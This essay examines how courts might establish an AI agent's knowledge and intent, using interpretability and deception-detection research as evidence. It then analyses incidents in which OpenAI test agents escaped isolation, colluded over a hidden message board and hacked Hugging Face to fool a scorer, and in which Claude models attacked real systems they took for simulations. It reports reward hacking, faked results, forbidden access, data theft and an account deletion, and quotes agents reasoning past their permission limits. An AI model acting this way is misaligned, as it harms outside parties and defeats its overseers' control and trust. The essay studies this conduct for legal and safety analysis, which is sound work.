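Information can be present in a model without affecting what the model does. A probe might detect that a billing code is wrong from activity that doesn't affect which code the model chooses. To find out whether the model uses this information, researchers have to alter it and see if the model's behaviour changes too.

Researchers can test whether a feature influences behaviour by steering, which means adding the feature's direction to the model's activations, or subtracting it, while the model is running. Anthropic tried this on a session in which Mythos Preview lacked the credentials to submit some code and searched another program's memory for them. A feature for unsafe and risky code was active during the search. When the researchers subtracted it, the model kept to ordinary ways of doing the task. When they added a lot of it, the model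 also searched less, because it called the task unsafe and refused. The feature therefore influenced the behaviour, but strengthening it did not simply increase wrongdoing. Anthropic suggests that the feature can both lead the model to consider a risky option and, at higher levels, discourage the model from taking it.

An expert can also change the input, as in the café example, where the same $4 price came with a clearance-sale label. For the billing agent, the expert could alter the treatment files so that the inflated code became correct. If the agent enters the same code either way, it probably wasn't using the information about the treatment. If it inflates bills only when the files offer a plausible excuse, that is strong evidence that it was using that information.

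*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) distinguishes a model's ability to tell what a flawed automatic grader will accept from its use of the flaw to cheat. In the paper's coding tasks, visible cheating appeared only in models with this ability, but safety training could partly suppress the cheating in those models.

### Asking the model

The easiest test is to ask the model. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, described models that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or tampering with the task. When asked about such strategies, the models disavowed them and showed awareness that users would not want this behaviour. METR concluded that misunderstanding the request did not explain the cheating.

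That is convincing evidence of what the models could work out, but weaker evidence of what was going on when they cheated. A model that reads the transcript afterwards can judge the conduct as any other reader could, just as a driver who watches a video of their own accident can see that they were going too fast. One check would be to give the same transcript to a different model. If that model condemns the cheating in the same terms, the first model's answer gives no special evidence of its own earlier state.

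*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), first published in October 2025, tests whether models can report on their internal states at all. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, recorded the activations that go with a known concept, added them to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed anything. The concept appeared nowhere in the text, so the model couldn't find the answer by rereading the conversation. The strongest model tested detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials.

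In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found moderate detection rates and no false alarms in similar experiments, and concluded that the ability comes mainly from the later stages of training. When they removed the internal directions involved in refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose to 7.3%. A model may therefore fail to report something it could report under other conditions, because of how its developer trained it to respond.

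Confessions are also unreliable. Cooney and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with 22 yes-or-no questions about its goals and training. It falsely confessed on four of them, including to having a hidden objective. When asked about specific bad habits it had never been trained to have, it confessed 17.5% to 20% of the time, compared with at most 2.5% for two newer models from the Chinese company Alibaba. An expert should therefore ask a model about things it certainly did not do before relying on its confessions.

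A model's denial can still provide evidence that it is lying. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared the probability a model gave to an admission with the probability it gave to a denial. Across the eight models with hidden goals, this comparison separated lies from honest denials about as well as the best probes did. The models had learned to deny their goals, but an admission was still more probable when there was something to admit than when there wasn't.

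### What the chain of thought leaves out

A chain of thought seems better than a later interview because the model writes it before acting, but it can leave out something that changed the model's answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions, once normally and once with a hint pointing to a particular answer. In cases where the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its chain of thought about 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%.

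Anthropic found similar omissions in Mythos Preview. In one task, the model was told not to use macros, but it used them anyway and put a line at the top of its script declaring that it hadn't. Its written reasoning didn't mention anyone checking the work, but the tool that describes activations in words produced phrases about a trick to mislead a grader. In another task, the model deleted a test file after being told not to modify test files, and the tool's descriptions mentioned grading for about 10% of the words the model processed.

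This is weaker evidence than the hint experiment provides. The describing tool can produce false details, and the sparse autoencoder found no matching feature for grading in the second task. Anthropic also did not test whether these internal signs influenced what the model did, so they suggest only that the information was present.

Mythos Preview also seemed to recognise some simulated situations as tests. In Anthropic's automated audits, 7.6% of the model's turns showed signs of this, and in most of those the model didn't mention it. A model that thinks a situation is a test may not represent any real victim. This possibility also came up in a September 2026 assessment of Claude models that said they were in a simulation.

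An incriminating chain of thought is therefore better evidence than an innocent one. If the billing agent wrote that a code was too high and then entered it, the information was at least available to the agent just before it acted. A court learns very little if the agent wrote nothing about the code. Developers can accidentally make an innocent chain of thought even weaker evidence, because a model rewarded in training for harmless-looking reasoning may learn to produce it. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite several incidents in which training put pressure on what models wrote in their chains of thought.

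### What a legal rule would need

None of these experiments shows that a model is aware of anything. Lindsey's title refers to "introspective awareness", but the experiment tests whether a model can detect and name a change in its own activity. A system might do that without experiencing the change. A failed test would not rule out experience either, since an animal can feel pain without being able to describe it.

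In criminal laws that require knowledge, "knowledge" generally means awareness, because legislators had people in mind. If a court applied such a law literally to a model, expert evidence from probes could not prove the charge, because probes cannot show that a model is aware of anything.

A civil rule that attributes an agent's knowledge to the company using it could require much less. Chopra's conditions, for instance, concern whether an agent has a piece of information and can use it to do its job. They require evidence that the information was present, and evidence from steering or altered inputs would help show that the agent could use it. The agent does not have to be able to report the information. B2C2's trading program could not have reported that Quoine's market was nearly empty, but it used that fact to set its price.

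Proving constructive knowledge requires none of the four. A court would look at what the agent's input contained and ask what a reasonable billing clerk would have realised from it. The saved treatment files are more useful for this than any probe. Tests inside the model would matter when the clerk's employer says that the agent overlooked something, because a knowing falsehood and an oversight can produce the same invoice.

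Intent is harder to prove than knowledge because it depends on what the agent was trying to achieve. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) says that Mythos Preview sometimes took improper actions to complete difficult tasks, but that the company does not believe the model has dangerous, coherent goals of its own. Lacking such goals would not help a human defendant much, because intent covers means as well as ends. If a model hides its cheating in runs where discovery would make it fail the task, but not in runs where nobody will check, the concealment looks like a means of completing the task.

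### Deciding which answers were lies

To measure how often a probe is right, researchers must already know which answers are lies. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that researchers usually don't know this. The paper focuses mainly on strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something.

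Some deceptive behaviour is only a reflex. An opossum plays dead when threatened, without thinking about what the predator believes. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have learned only a response to the name. This is a problem for some of the most impressive results. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) recounts how simple probes could recognise "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave after a trigger, with a ranking accuracy above 99%. The probes may have detected the trigger's effect on the model rather than deception.

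Role-play also makes it harder to tell whether a model is lying. One widely used test casts the model as a secret service agent who must tell the President whether there has been a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false answer, but it also described its own ramrod-straight posture and racing heart, as if writing fiction. Asked who was most likely to send prompts like these, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. Perhaps Gemini wasn't lying, just as an actor who says false lines on stage isn't lying to the audience.

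A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, Gemini maintained this under questioning and was very hard to persuade otherwise. Its statement "I am Qwen" was false but may have been sincere.

Hollinsworth and colleagues reply by giving up on deceptive intent and looking for knowing falsehoods, statements that the model believes are false. They accept three kinds of evidence for a belief:

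1. The text in front of the model clearly establishes the fact, for instance in the result of a search.
2. The model reliably states the fact when nothing gives it a reason to say otherwise.
3. The model could not have done well in training without learning the fact.

This approach avoids having to prove a strategy and suits the law better, because fraud rules often depend on whether someone knew a statement was false. But Smith and colleagues had already pointed out that it still requires knowing what the model believes.

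The training data relies mainly on the first kind of evidence, which assumes that a competent model believes whatever its input clearly shows. This assumption is close to constructive knowledge. A model that overlooked a fact in the input would get the same label as one that registered it and lied. Most of the answers also came from existing datasets or other models, so the model under study was usually processing a falsehood it hadn't written. A probe trained on this data might detect that an answer contradicts the input but not whether it is a lie or a mistake, which is what the hospital's lawyers would be arguing about.

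The team's tests on hidden goals and political questions are a partial answer, because the input in those tests doesn't reveal the lie. Another partial answer is a test in which a model gave the same answer to a question ten times out of ten, then switched after seeing a supposed answer key. The new answer might be sincere, since an answer key is a good reason to change one's mind. But the team asked the probe to judge a further claim, that the model would have given the new answer without the key, and a sincere change of mind doesn't make that claim true.

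Cooney and colleagues tried to confirm the models' beliefs separately. They asked the model that supposedly took its user for a woman to translate a sentence into French, where the grammar depends on the speaker's gender, and it chose feminine forms. On unfamiliar tasks like this, their newer models acted on the trained belief 78% of the time. The researchers also kept only the lies in which the chain of thought showed the belief. This makes the labels more trustworthy, but proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection, so the test contains only lies that another method could detect. This is partly why a program that reads the chain of thought did best on these models, with 82% balanced accuracy.

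The criticism is strongest against claims that a model was scheming. It is weaker when an agent's actions contradict its statements, because the actions are separate evidence of what it believed. If the billing agent told the hospital that a patient had major surgery but ordered supplies for a minor procedure, the order would be reason to suspect that it had the right information, even without a theory of deception.

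### Screening many runs and investigating one

Even with perfect labels, the meaning of a flag depends on how common wrongdoing is. Suppose a probe catches 95% of knowing wrongdoing and raises false alarms on 1% of innocent runs. A company uses it to screen a million runs, and one run in 10,000 involves knowing wrongdoing:

- Guilty runs: 100, of which the probe flags 95
- Innocent runs: 999,900, of which the probe flags 9,999
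- Chance that a flagged run is guilty: 95 ÷ (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

The probe classifies 99% of all runs correctly, but more than 99% of its flags are false. The flags are still useful because they narrow a million runs to about 10,000 that somebody can check. However, a flag alone is far too little evidence to conclude that an agent knew it was doing wrong.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, looked for sabotage by four AI models in simulated research work. A language model graded the transcripts and flagged some as sabotage. People reviewed a sample of the flagged transcripts and found that every one in the sample was a false alarm.

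Now suppose that auditors have found one batch of false codes, and that the other evidence makes it equally likely that the agent knew they were false or made a mistake. The same probe flags the batch:

0.5 × 0.95 ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.01) ≈ 99%

The difference comes from the evidence that led investigators to this batch, since the probe is no better than before. That evidence must be separate from the probe's flag. If they looked at the batch only because the probe had flagged it, they can't start from a 50% chance of guilt and then count the flag as further evidence.

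A missing flag matters to the defence. With the same even odds, an unflagged batch has about a 5% chance of being knowing wrongdoing. That chance rises to about 21% if the probe catches only 73.2% of cases, as Goldowsky-Dill's probe did in the corrected test.

The 99% figure also depends on where the false-alarm rate came from. A rate of 1% on ordinary conversations is useful for screening ordinary conversations. In the hospital inquiry, the innocent explanation is that the agent made a billing error, so the relevant number is how often the probe flags honest billing errors. If that were 20%, a flag would mean about an 83% chance of knowing wrongdoing:

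0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.20) ≈ 83%

An expert would have to measure this on errors the agent could not have known about, for example by giving it treatment files with misleading entries. The result might be much worse than 1%. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that long coding sessions produced false alarms unless the researchers asked a more specific question about a hidden task, and they say false alarms may be a problem in real use.

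Unlike a person's thoughts, a model's activations can largely be reproduced later, because they follow from its parameters and the text it has processed. An expert can run the same text through the same model, but only if the company has kept that version of the model and the complete text, including any hidden instructions. An approximate reconstruction could give the wrong answer. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and deny doing so, but to behave normally with free users. Their probe flagged 94% of its denials to business customers and only 2% of the same denials to free users. They suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when dealing with free users. An expert who tested the model only through a free account could therefore wrongly conclude that it never had the goal.

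Error rates can also change when developers use the detector in training. If a developer penalises a model whenever a probe flags it, the model may become more honest, or its internal activity may change so that the probe no longer detects its lies. Anthropic says it never used feature activations as a direct training signal for Mythos Preview. A court would want to know whether this was also true of the model in its case.

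## OpenAI's models and the intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other AI developers. The agents were trying to get a better score on the test. Nobody at OpenAI told them to attack another company, and OpenAI discovered the agents' involvement only on 20 July, nine days after they first broke in.

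A person who did this deliberately would be committing a federal crime. The evidence about both the agents and the company is unusually good, because the agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked and OpenAI has published an account of what its staff noticed and when.

### How the agents got out

The test, called ExploitGym, measures hacking ability. Each of its 898 tasks gives an agent a piece of software with a known security flaw, and the agent must exploit that flaw to retrieve a secret string of text called a flag. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure the most they could do. The agents worked in isolated virtual computers without direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages through a shared internal service.

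Some of the tasks were probably impossible, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to pass. They found that they could leave each other messages on the package service and exploit flaws in it to reach the internet. From 11 July, they used leaked login credentials and further security flaws to enter Hugging Face's servers. They gained administrator-level control of parts of its infrastructure and took private data, including four code repositories.

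METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. About 95% of the agents ran on an experimental model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. For the investigation, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI analysing about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

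The agents did not need to attack Hugging Face to cheat on the test. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to calculate the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they believed an automatic scorer would check whether they had obtained each flag in the permitted way. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how to fool this scorer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

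### What the agents wrote about permission

The agents had instructions to use only the specified flaw, and many recognised that Hugging Face was off limits. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes an agent that noted it was attacking an outside company with a leaked credential. The agent called this "arguably unauthorized" and added, "Yet goal solution." METR quotes another agent that wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A third acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

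METR found no agent that concluded the attack was an intended part of the task. Ethical concerns rarely changed what the agents did, though a few held back. One called the activity malicious and decided to avoid it. Another kept using its stolen access but chose not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third considered emailing the owner of a private dataset from a hacked system to ask for access, but dropped the idea after another agent objected that this would be social engineering. At most six agents considered reporting the activity to a human, including one that wrote, "We can notify? No user," and none of them tried to.

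In late July, Fortune (2026) had reported that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". It cited a Hugging Face employee, Adrien Carreira, who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Carreira may well be right, but an agent can know that it is intruding on someone else's system without intending to damage it.

These quotations are fairly strong evidence that some agents had the relevant information, but we can't tell from them how many of the 700 did. METR's scans for this kind of awareness covered only 10 to 30 transcripts. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found that it tended to adopt the perspective of the agent it was reading about, which could have made its summaries too charitable. At least 96 transcripts also contained command results that agents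 had faked, although the fakes METR found were small and obvious tests.

Some agents held back, which suggests that information about permission could affect an agent's behaviour. Most of the agents that had this information seem to have gone ahead anyway.

### Intention as what an agent would otherwise have done

Knowing that access is unauthorised is different from intending it. Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed a definition of intention that avoids the question of consciousness in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have had no reason to act as it did had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. For an agent that chooses action *a* over an alternative *b*, the test is:

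EU(a) ≤ EU(b, with the outcome guaranteed)

EU is expected utility, the value of the possible results to the agent, weighted by how probable the agent thinks they are.

Suppose a burglar can throw a brick through a window or go home. If the window is open, the burglar will climb in and take a painting worth 10. Throwing the brick costs 1 in effort and wakes a neighbour, which the burglar dislikes by 2. Throwing it is therefore worth 10 − 1 − 2 = 7, and going home is worth 0. To find out what the burglar intends, guarantee each result in turn and see whether not throwing the brick becomes at least as good as throwing it:

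- **The burglar gets the painting anyway.** Not throwing is now worth 10, so the burglar intends to get the painting.
- **The window is open anyway.** Not throwing is again worth 10, because the burglar can climb in. The burglar intends to open the window, as a means to the painting.
- **The neighbour wakes up anyway.** Not throwing is worth −2, so the burglar still throws the brick. Waking the neighbour is a side effect, even if the burglar is certain it will happen.

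The test has to be more complicated if the burglar has two motives. If the room also contains a vase worth 10, throwing the brick is worth 17. When only the painting is guaranteed, not throwing is worth 10, so the burglar still breaks in for the vase. The simple test would wrongly imply that he doesn't intend to get the painting. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner solve this by allowing several outcomes to be guaranteed together. With both objects guaranteed, not throwing is worth 20, so the burglar intends to get both.

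Many of the agents had more than one motive. METR's software classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It labeled 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts, so at least 86 received both labels. The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail.

If the labels are roughly right, most of the agents intended to get into Hugging Face's servers. An agent that already had access would have had no reason to break in, just as the burglar has no reason to break an open window. The agents wanted access to get the information, and they wanted the information to get a passing score. The cost to Hugging Face of investigating and repairing its systems was a side effect, because the agents would have had the same reasons to attack even if Hugging Face would have had to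 pay that cost anyway. The scorer they feared didn't exist, but that doesn't change what they intended, because intention depends on what an agent believes.

This argument relies on what the agents wrote about their motives. Francis Rhys Ward and co-authors developed the definition further in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) and used it to infer the intentions of AI systems from their behaviour. Their method resembles altering the billing agent's files, except that the change stops an action from serving its suspected purpose. An expert could rerun the test and tell the agents, truthfully, that the scorer checks only the flag. If they submitted the flags they had calculated and left Hugging Face alone, that would be strong evidence that they had attacked it in the original run to pass the test. If they attacked anyway, they probably had another purpose, such as helping other agents, which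 METR's software detected in 21 of the 100.

METR could not run the main model because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident. But OpenAI kept the model's parameters, so an expert in a lawsuit might be able to run the experiment.

By this definition, a chess program that gives up a pawn to win a queen intends to win the queen. Nobody would prosecute the program, which is a good reason not to treat this kind of intention as sufficient for punishment. A court might still need the distinction between means and side effects to decide whether the agents entered Hugging Face's servers on purpose or by accident.

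### What people at OpenAI saw

OpenAI's staff had several warnings before the intrusion, but different people received them.

| Date in 2026 | Who | What they saw and did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team | Saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | On-call responders | Traced a security alert to ExploitGym agents that were using the package service as a message board and as a route into the network; advised that the test did not need to stop |
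| 5 July | Incident responders | Investigated an outage and found that someone or something had gained administrator control of the package service; took it offline |
| 7 July | Staff running the tests | Resumed them on a rebuilt service, with some of the flaws fixed |
| 19–20 July | Security staff | Investigated a new alert, found stolen Hugging Face credentials, and connected the agents to the intrusion |

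According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. Nobody seems to have known about the intrusion while it was happening. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was safe. OpenAI probably would not have started with that question if it had known its agents were responsible.

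The decision on 27 June matters most for judging recklessness. The responders that day knew that agents in this particular test were communicating and moving through the network in ways they were not supposed to. The responders were reckless if they recognised a substantial risk to outsiders and let the test continue without a good reason, but at most negligent if they thought the agents were only misusing an internal tool.

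### Adding up what employees knew

If a court can combine what different employees knew, no single employee needs to have known everything. The courts allowed this in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a case over unreported cash withdrawals. Banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000. A customer repeatedly withdrew more than that by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000. The trial judge told the jury that if different employees each knew one part of the reporting requirement, the bank knew all of it. The appeals court approved this instruction, reasoning that companies divide knowledge among their employees as they divide work.

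In *The Mythology of Aggregate Corporate Knowledge* (1997), Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein argued that the case was really about a bank that deliberately avoided the truth, and that later readers had read too much into it. In 2010, another federal appeals court refused to use combined knowledge to prove that a government contractor had knowingly submitted false claims. The judges thought that using it would make companies liable based on a loose kind of constructive knowledge, when the law required more.

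Under pooling, OpenAI would have known by 7 July that its agents had reached the internet against the rules, were cooperating through a hidden channel, and had probably taken over an internal service. It would also have known that it was about to give more agents the same hacking test with the filters off.

Even with its employees' knowledge combined, OpenAI would not know that its models were going to break into Hugging Face. The bank's employees together knew about a transaction that the bank had to report, while OpenAI's employees together knew only of a serious risk that something would go wrong. Awareness of a risk is part of recklessness, but recklessness also requires someone to consciously disregard the risk, and a court can't establish that anyone did so by combining facts known to people who never spoke to each other.

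Pooling is more convincing as evidence of negligence. A company that runs dangerous tests should have a way to pass warnings from the team that sees them to the people who decide whether to continue. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, and is changing its procedures for passing on such signals.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it. Congress changed "knowingly" to "intentionally" in this offence in 1986 to avoid punishing people who entered someone else's files by mistake. On the public evidence, nobody at OpenAI intended to access Hugging Face's computers without authorisation.

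*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a law firm's note to its clients, suggests that prosecutors could use another clause, which covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". It argues that it could be reckless to switch off the safeguards on a powerful model, tell it to exploit software, and leave it a path to the internet. That may be right, but under this clause recklessness is enough only for the damage. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the access was intentional, which is the difficult part.

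The note also cites *United States v. Morris* (1991), about an early program that spread by itself. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released it in 1988 to show how weak computer security was. He didn't want it to disrupt anything, so he made it check whether each computer already had a copy. In case administrators programmed their computers to answer yes falsely, he had it install another copy after every seventh yes. This turned out to be far too often, and computers at universities and military sites crashed or stopped responding. The Second Circuit upheld his conviction because the government had to prove only that he intended the unauthorised access, not the damage.

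*Morris* shows that people can be guilty of hacking through a program they no longer control. But Morris designed his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI tried to keep its agents away from them. The cases would be more alike if someone at OpenAI had been practically certain that the agents would break into outside systems and had started the test anyway. Even then, a court would have to decide whether practical certainty counts as intent under this law.

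The law also requires the access to be unauthorised, and this requirement has been the main point of dispute over AI shopping agents. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over a browser that could log in to customers' Amazon accounts and buy things for them. The customers had given permission, but Amazon had told Perplexity to stop. In March 2026 a federal judge in California found that Amazon would probably win, because the customers' permission did not count as authorisation from Amazon. Perplexity appealed to the Ninth Circuit.

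Even under Perplexity's view, there would be no good argument for the Hugging Face agents' access. They used credentials that account holders had exposed by accident, so they had permission from neither the account holders nor Hugging Face. But Perplexity could hardly deny that it intended its browser to access Amazon.

### Three ways to read the case

On one reading, the intent came from the models. They chose the target, many of them apparently recognised that they had no permission, and they needed the access to reach their goal. If a human employee had done this for an employer's benefit, a court could attribute the act and the state of mind to the company.

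However, even if the agents had been people, the rule for employees would not clearly make OpenAI liable. An employee acts outside the scope of the job by pursuing an independent course of conduct that isn't meant to serve any purpose of the employer. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could hack, and cheating made the measurement worse. The agents were more like exam candidates who break into the examiner's office than employees who break into a competitor's. OpenAI could still be liable for failing to supervise them, but that liability would depend on OpenAI's own fault, not the agents' intent.

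A second reading is that nobody had the required intent, because the staff didn't plan the intrusion and software can't have a guilty mind. This is probably correct under present criminal law, but it is unsatisfying for Hugging Face, because the company with the most control over the agents would escape punishment by losing that control. Cohen and colleagues quote a critic who blamed "human hubris, not rogue AI", because people had decided to switch off the safeguards. That criticism is fair, but being overconfident in making that decision doesn't amount to intending to break into Hugging Face.

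The third reading, which seems best, is that this is a negligence case. Hugging Face would argue that a careful company that discovers that someone or something has taken over one of its internal services does not resume a hacking test two days later without understanding how that happened and what the agents have been doing. It would not need to prove what any agent knew or wanted. OpenAI also had a promising precaution available. It already monitored the chains of thought of its internal coding agents, but had put less emphasis on monitoring research tests like this one. It says its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

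OpenAI would have some reasonable answers. It expanded that monitoring after the incident, so the system's success in hindsight doesn't prove that an ordinary monitor would have worked in July. It had isolated the agents, and they escaped through flaws nobody had known about. It also describes the incident as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. These points are much stronger for the first escape in May than for the decision to continue in July. Hugging Face might have more trouble recovering its losses, because American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial harm in negligence cases.

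### The first lawsuit

By early October 2026, Hugging Face had not sued, and no criminal charge or settlement had become public. But Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit law group, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST alleges both that the agents "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face without permission and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused this "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness".

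LASST relies on California's computer crime law, which applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone else to do so. Knowledge is easier to prove than intent, but the allegation about OpenAI's employees still looks weak. The company's enquiry to Hugging Face on 17 July suggests that the employees had no actual knowledge of the intrusion. Wilful blindness requires deliberate steps to avoid the truth, but the employees investigated the alerts of 27 June and 5 July, even if they drew the wrong conclusions.

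Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that LASST also cites a California law, in force since January, that prevents a company that developed or used an AI system from defending itself by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". LASST must still prove the rest of its claim, including knowledge. For the allegation about the agents, the court would have to decide whether an agent's written recognition that it had no permission can count as OpenAI's knowledge.

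The suit may never get that far. LASST is suing under an unfair competition law that requires it to show that it was itself injured. It claims as its injury the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing regulators and others about the incident. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

LASST is seeking an order rather than damages. The order would, among other things, forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing other people's computers without authorisation, directly or through its agents. If only the knowledge of OpenAI's staff counts, the company could have obeyed that part of the order throughout July and the intrusion would still have happened.

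## Claude models that said they were in a simulation

On 30 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic announced that its Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during hacking tests. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had written that they had no permission to be there, but some of the Claude models had written that everything they were attacking was simulated. A person who sincerely believed that might have a defence. Anthropic at first accepted that the models believed it, but withdrew that claim in September after running experiments on them.

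### Three intrusions

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched through 141,006 test runs and described the search in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The tests gave the models a fictional scenario in which, as in OpenAI's test, they had to break into a machine and retrieve a secret piece of text. In the prompt, Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but set no limits on where they could look for the secret. The machines did have internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests.

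Six of the runs led to intrusions:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** failed to find the secret on its intended target, then came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. In four separate runs, it recognised that the company's system was real and attacked it anyway, usually on the assumption that it was part of the exercise. It took user data, and in one run it deleted a user's account.
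- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python software. It expected the fictional company to install the package, but 15 real systems did. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and the model used credentials from that system to get into the company's database.
- **An unreleased research model** lost its target when the machine shut down on schedule. It looked for another and broke into an unrelated company's systems. It later concluded that the company was real and stopped.

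In July, Anthropic blamed the test set-up more than the models. It thought the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they found were simulated. It also noted that only the newest of the three, the research model, stopped when it realised its target was real.

### When a mistake is a defence

A false belief about the circumstances, which lawyers call a mistake of fact, can clear a defendant if it means they lacked the mental state the offence requires. In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), a scrap dealer took rusting bomb casings from an Air Force bombing range in Michigan and sold them for $84. The range had keep-out signs, but he said he had thought the casings were abandoned. The trial judge would not let the jury consider this. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because someone who sincerely thinks property is abandoned does not knowingly steal it.

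His belief did not have to be reasonable. Under the *Model Penal Code*, whether a mistake excuses depends on the mental state that the offence requires:

| The offence requires | Honest and reasonable mistake | Honest but unreasonable mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Intent or knowledge | Excuses | Excuses |
| Recklessness | Excuses | Excuses only if the defendant was unaware of the risk |
| Negligence | Excuses | Does not excuse, if the mistake was careless enough |
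| None (strict liability) | Does not excuse | Does not excuse |

For certain crimes, some American states require the mistake to be reasonable. An unreasonable belief is also harder to prove, since jurors may doubt that anyone held it.

A mistake is a defence only if it concerns a fact that matters to the offence. A burglar who breaks into number 14 thinking it is number 12 has no defence. Under a law against knowingly entering a computer without permission, the facts that matter here are whether the system belonged to a real outsider and whether that outsider had agreed to the attack.

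If the models had been people, the July account would suggest a different legal mental state for each. Opus 4.7 knew that its target was real but wrongly believed it had permission, much as Morissette wrongly believed the casings had been abandoned. The research model was honestly mistaken until it recognised that the company was real. It would have had no excuse for continuing after that, but it stopped.

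Mythos 5 is harder to classify. When it first tried to register with PyPI, it wrote that the site's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet". It then reasoned that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be an attack on the outside world and "NOT okay", but decided that it was probably in a simulation. This could be an honest mistake, recklessness or wilful blindness, depending on how it reached that conclusion.

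### What Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) concedes that the company should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It also discloses a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried to give up, but the command for abandoning the task didn't work. It then broke into an outside system, and it tried to give up seven more times during the run. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

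The reassessment describes two faults. One is biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence selectively to justify carrying on. The other is recklessness, which Anthropic defines as a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. This definition describes behaviour, but legal recklessness also requires awareness of the risk, so Anthropic's finding does not settle whether a court would call the models reckless.

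Anthropic studied Mythos 5 most closely, using a session of almost 1,900 numbered actions. It published a lightly redacted transcript so that others could check its analysis.

### The same evidence outside the session

Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the result of each action, such as a web page or an error message, without the preceding text, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. In its chain of thought during the incident, the model had clearly treated the evidence as real for only three of its actions, or about 1%. It had treated the evidence as part of the simulation for 72% of its actions and had not indicated either view for the rest.

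This shows that the model was able to recognise the signs. *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, a commentary by the Italian technology company noze, concludes that the session's context suppressed this ability. The result looks like a test for constructive knowledge.

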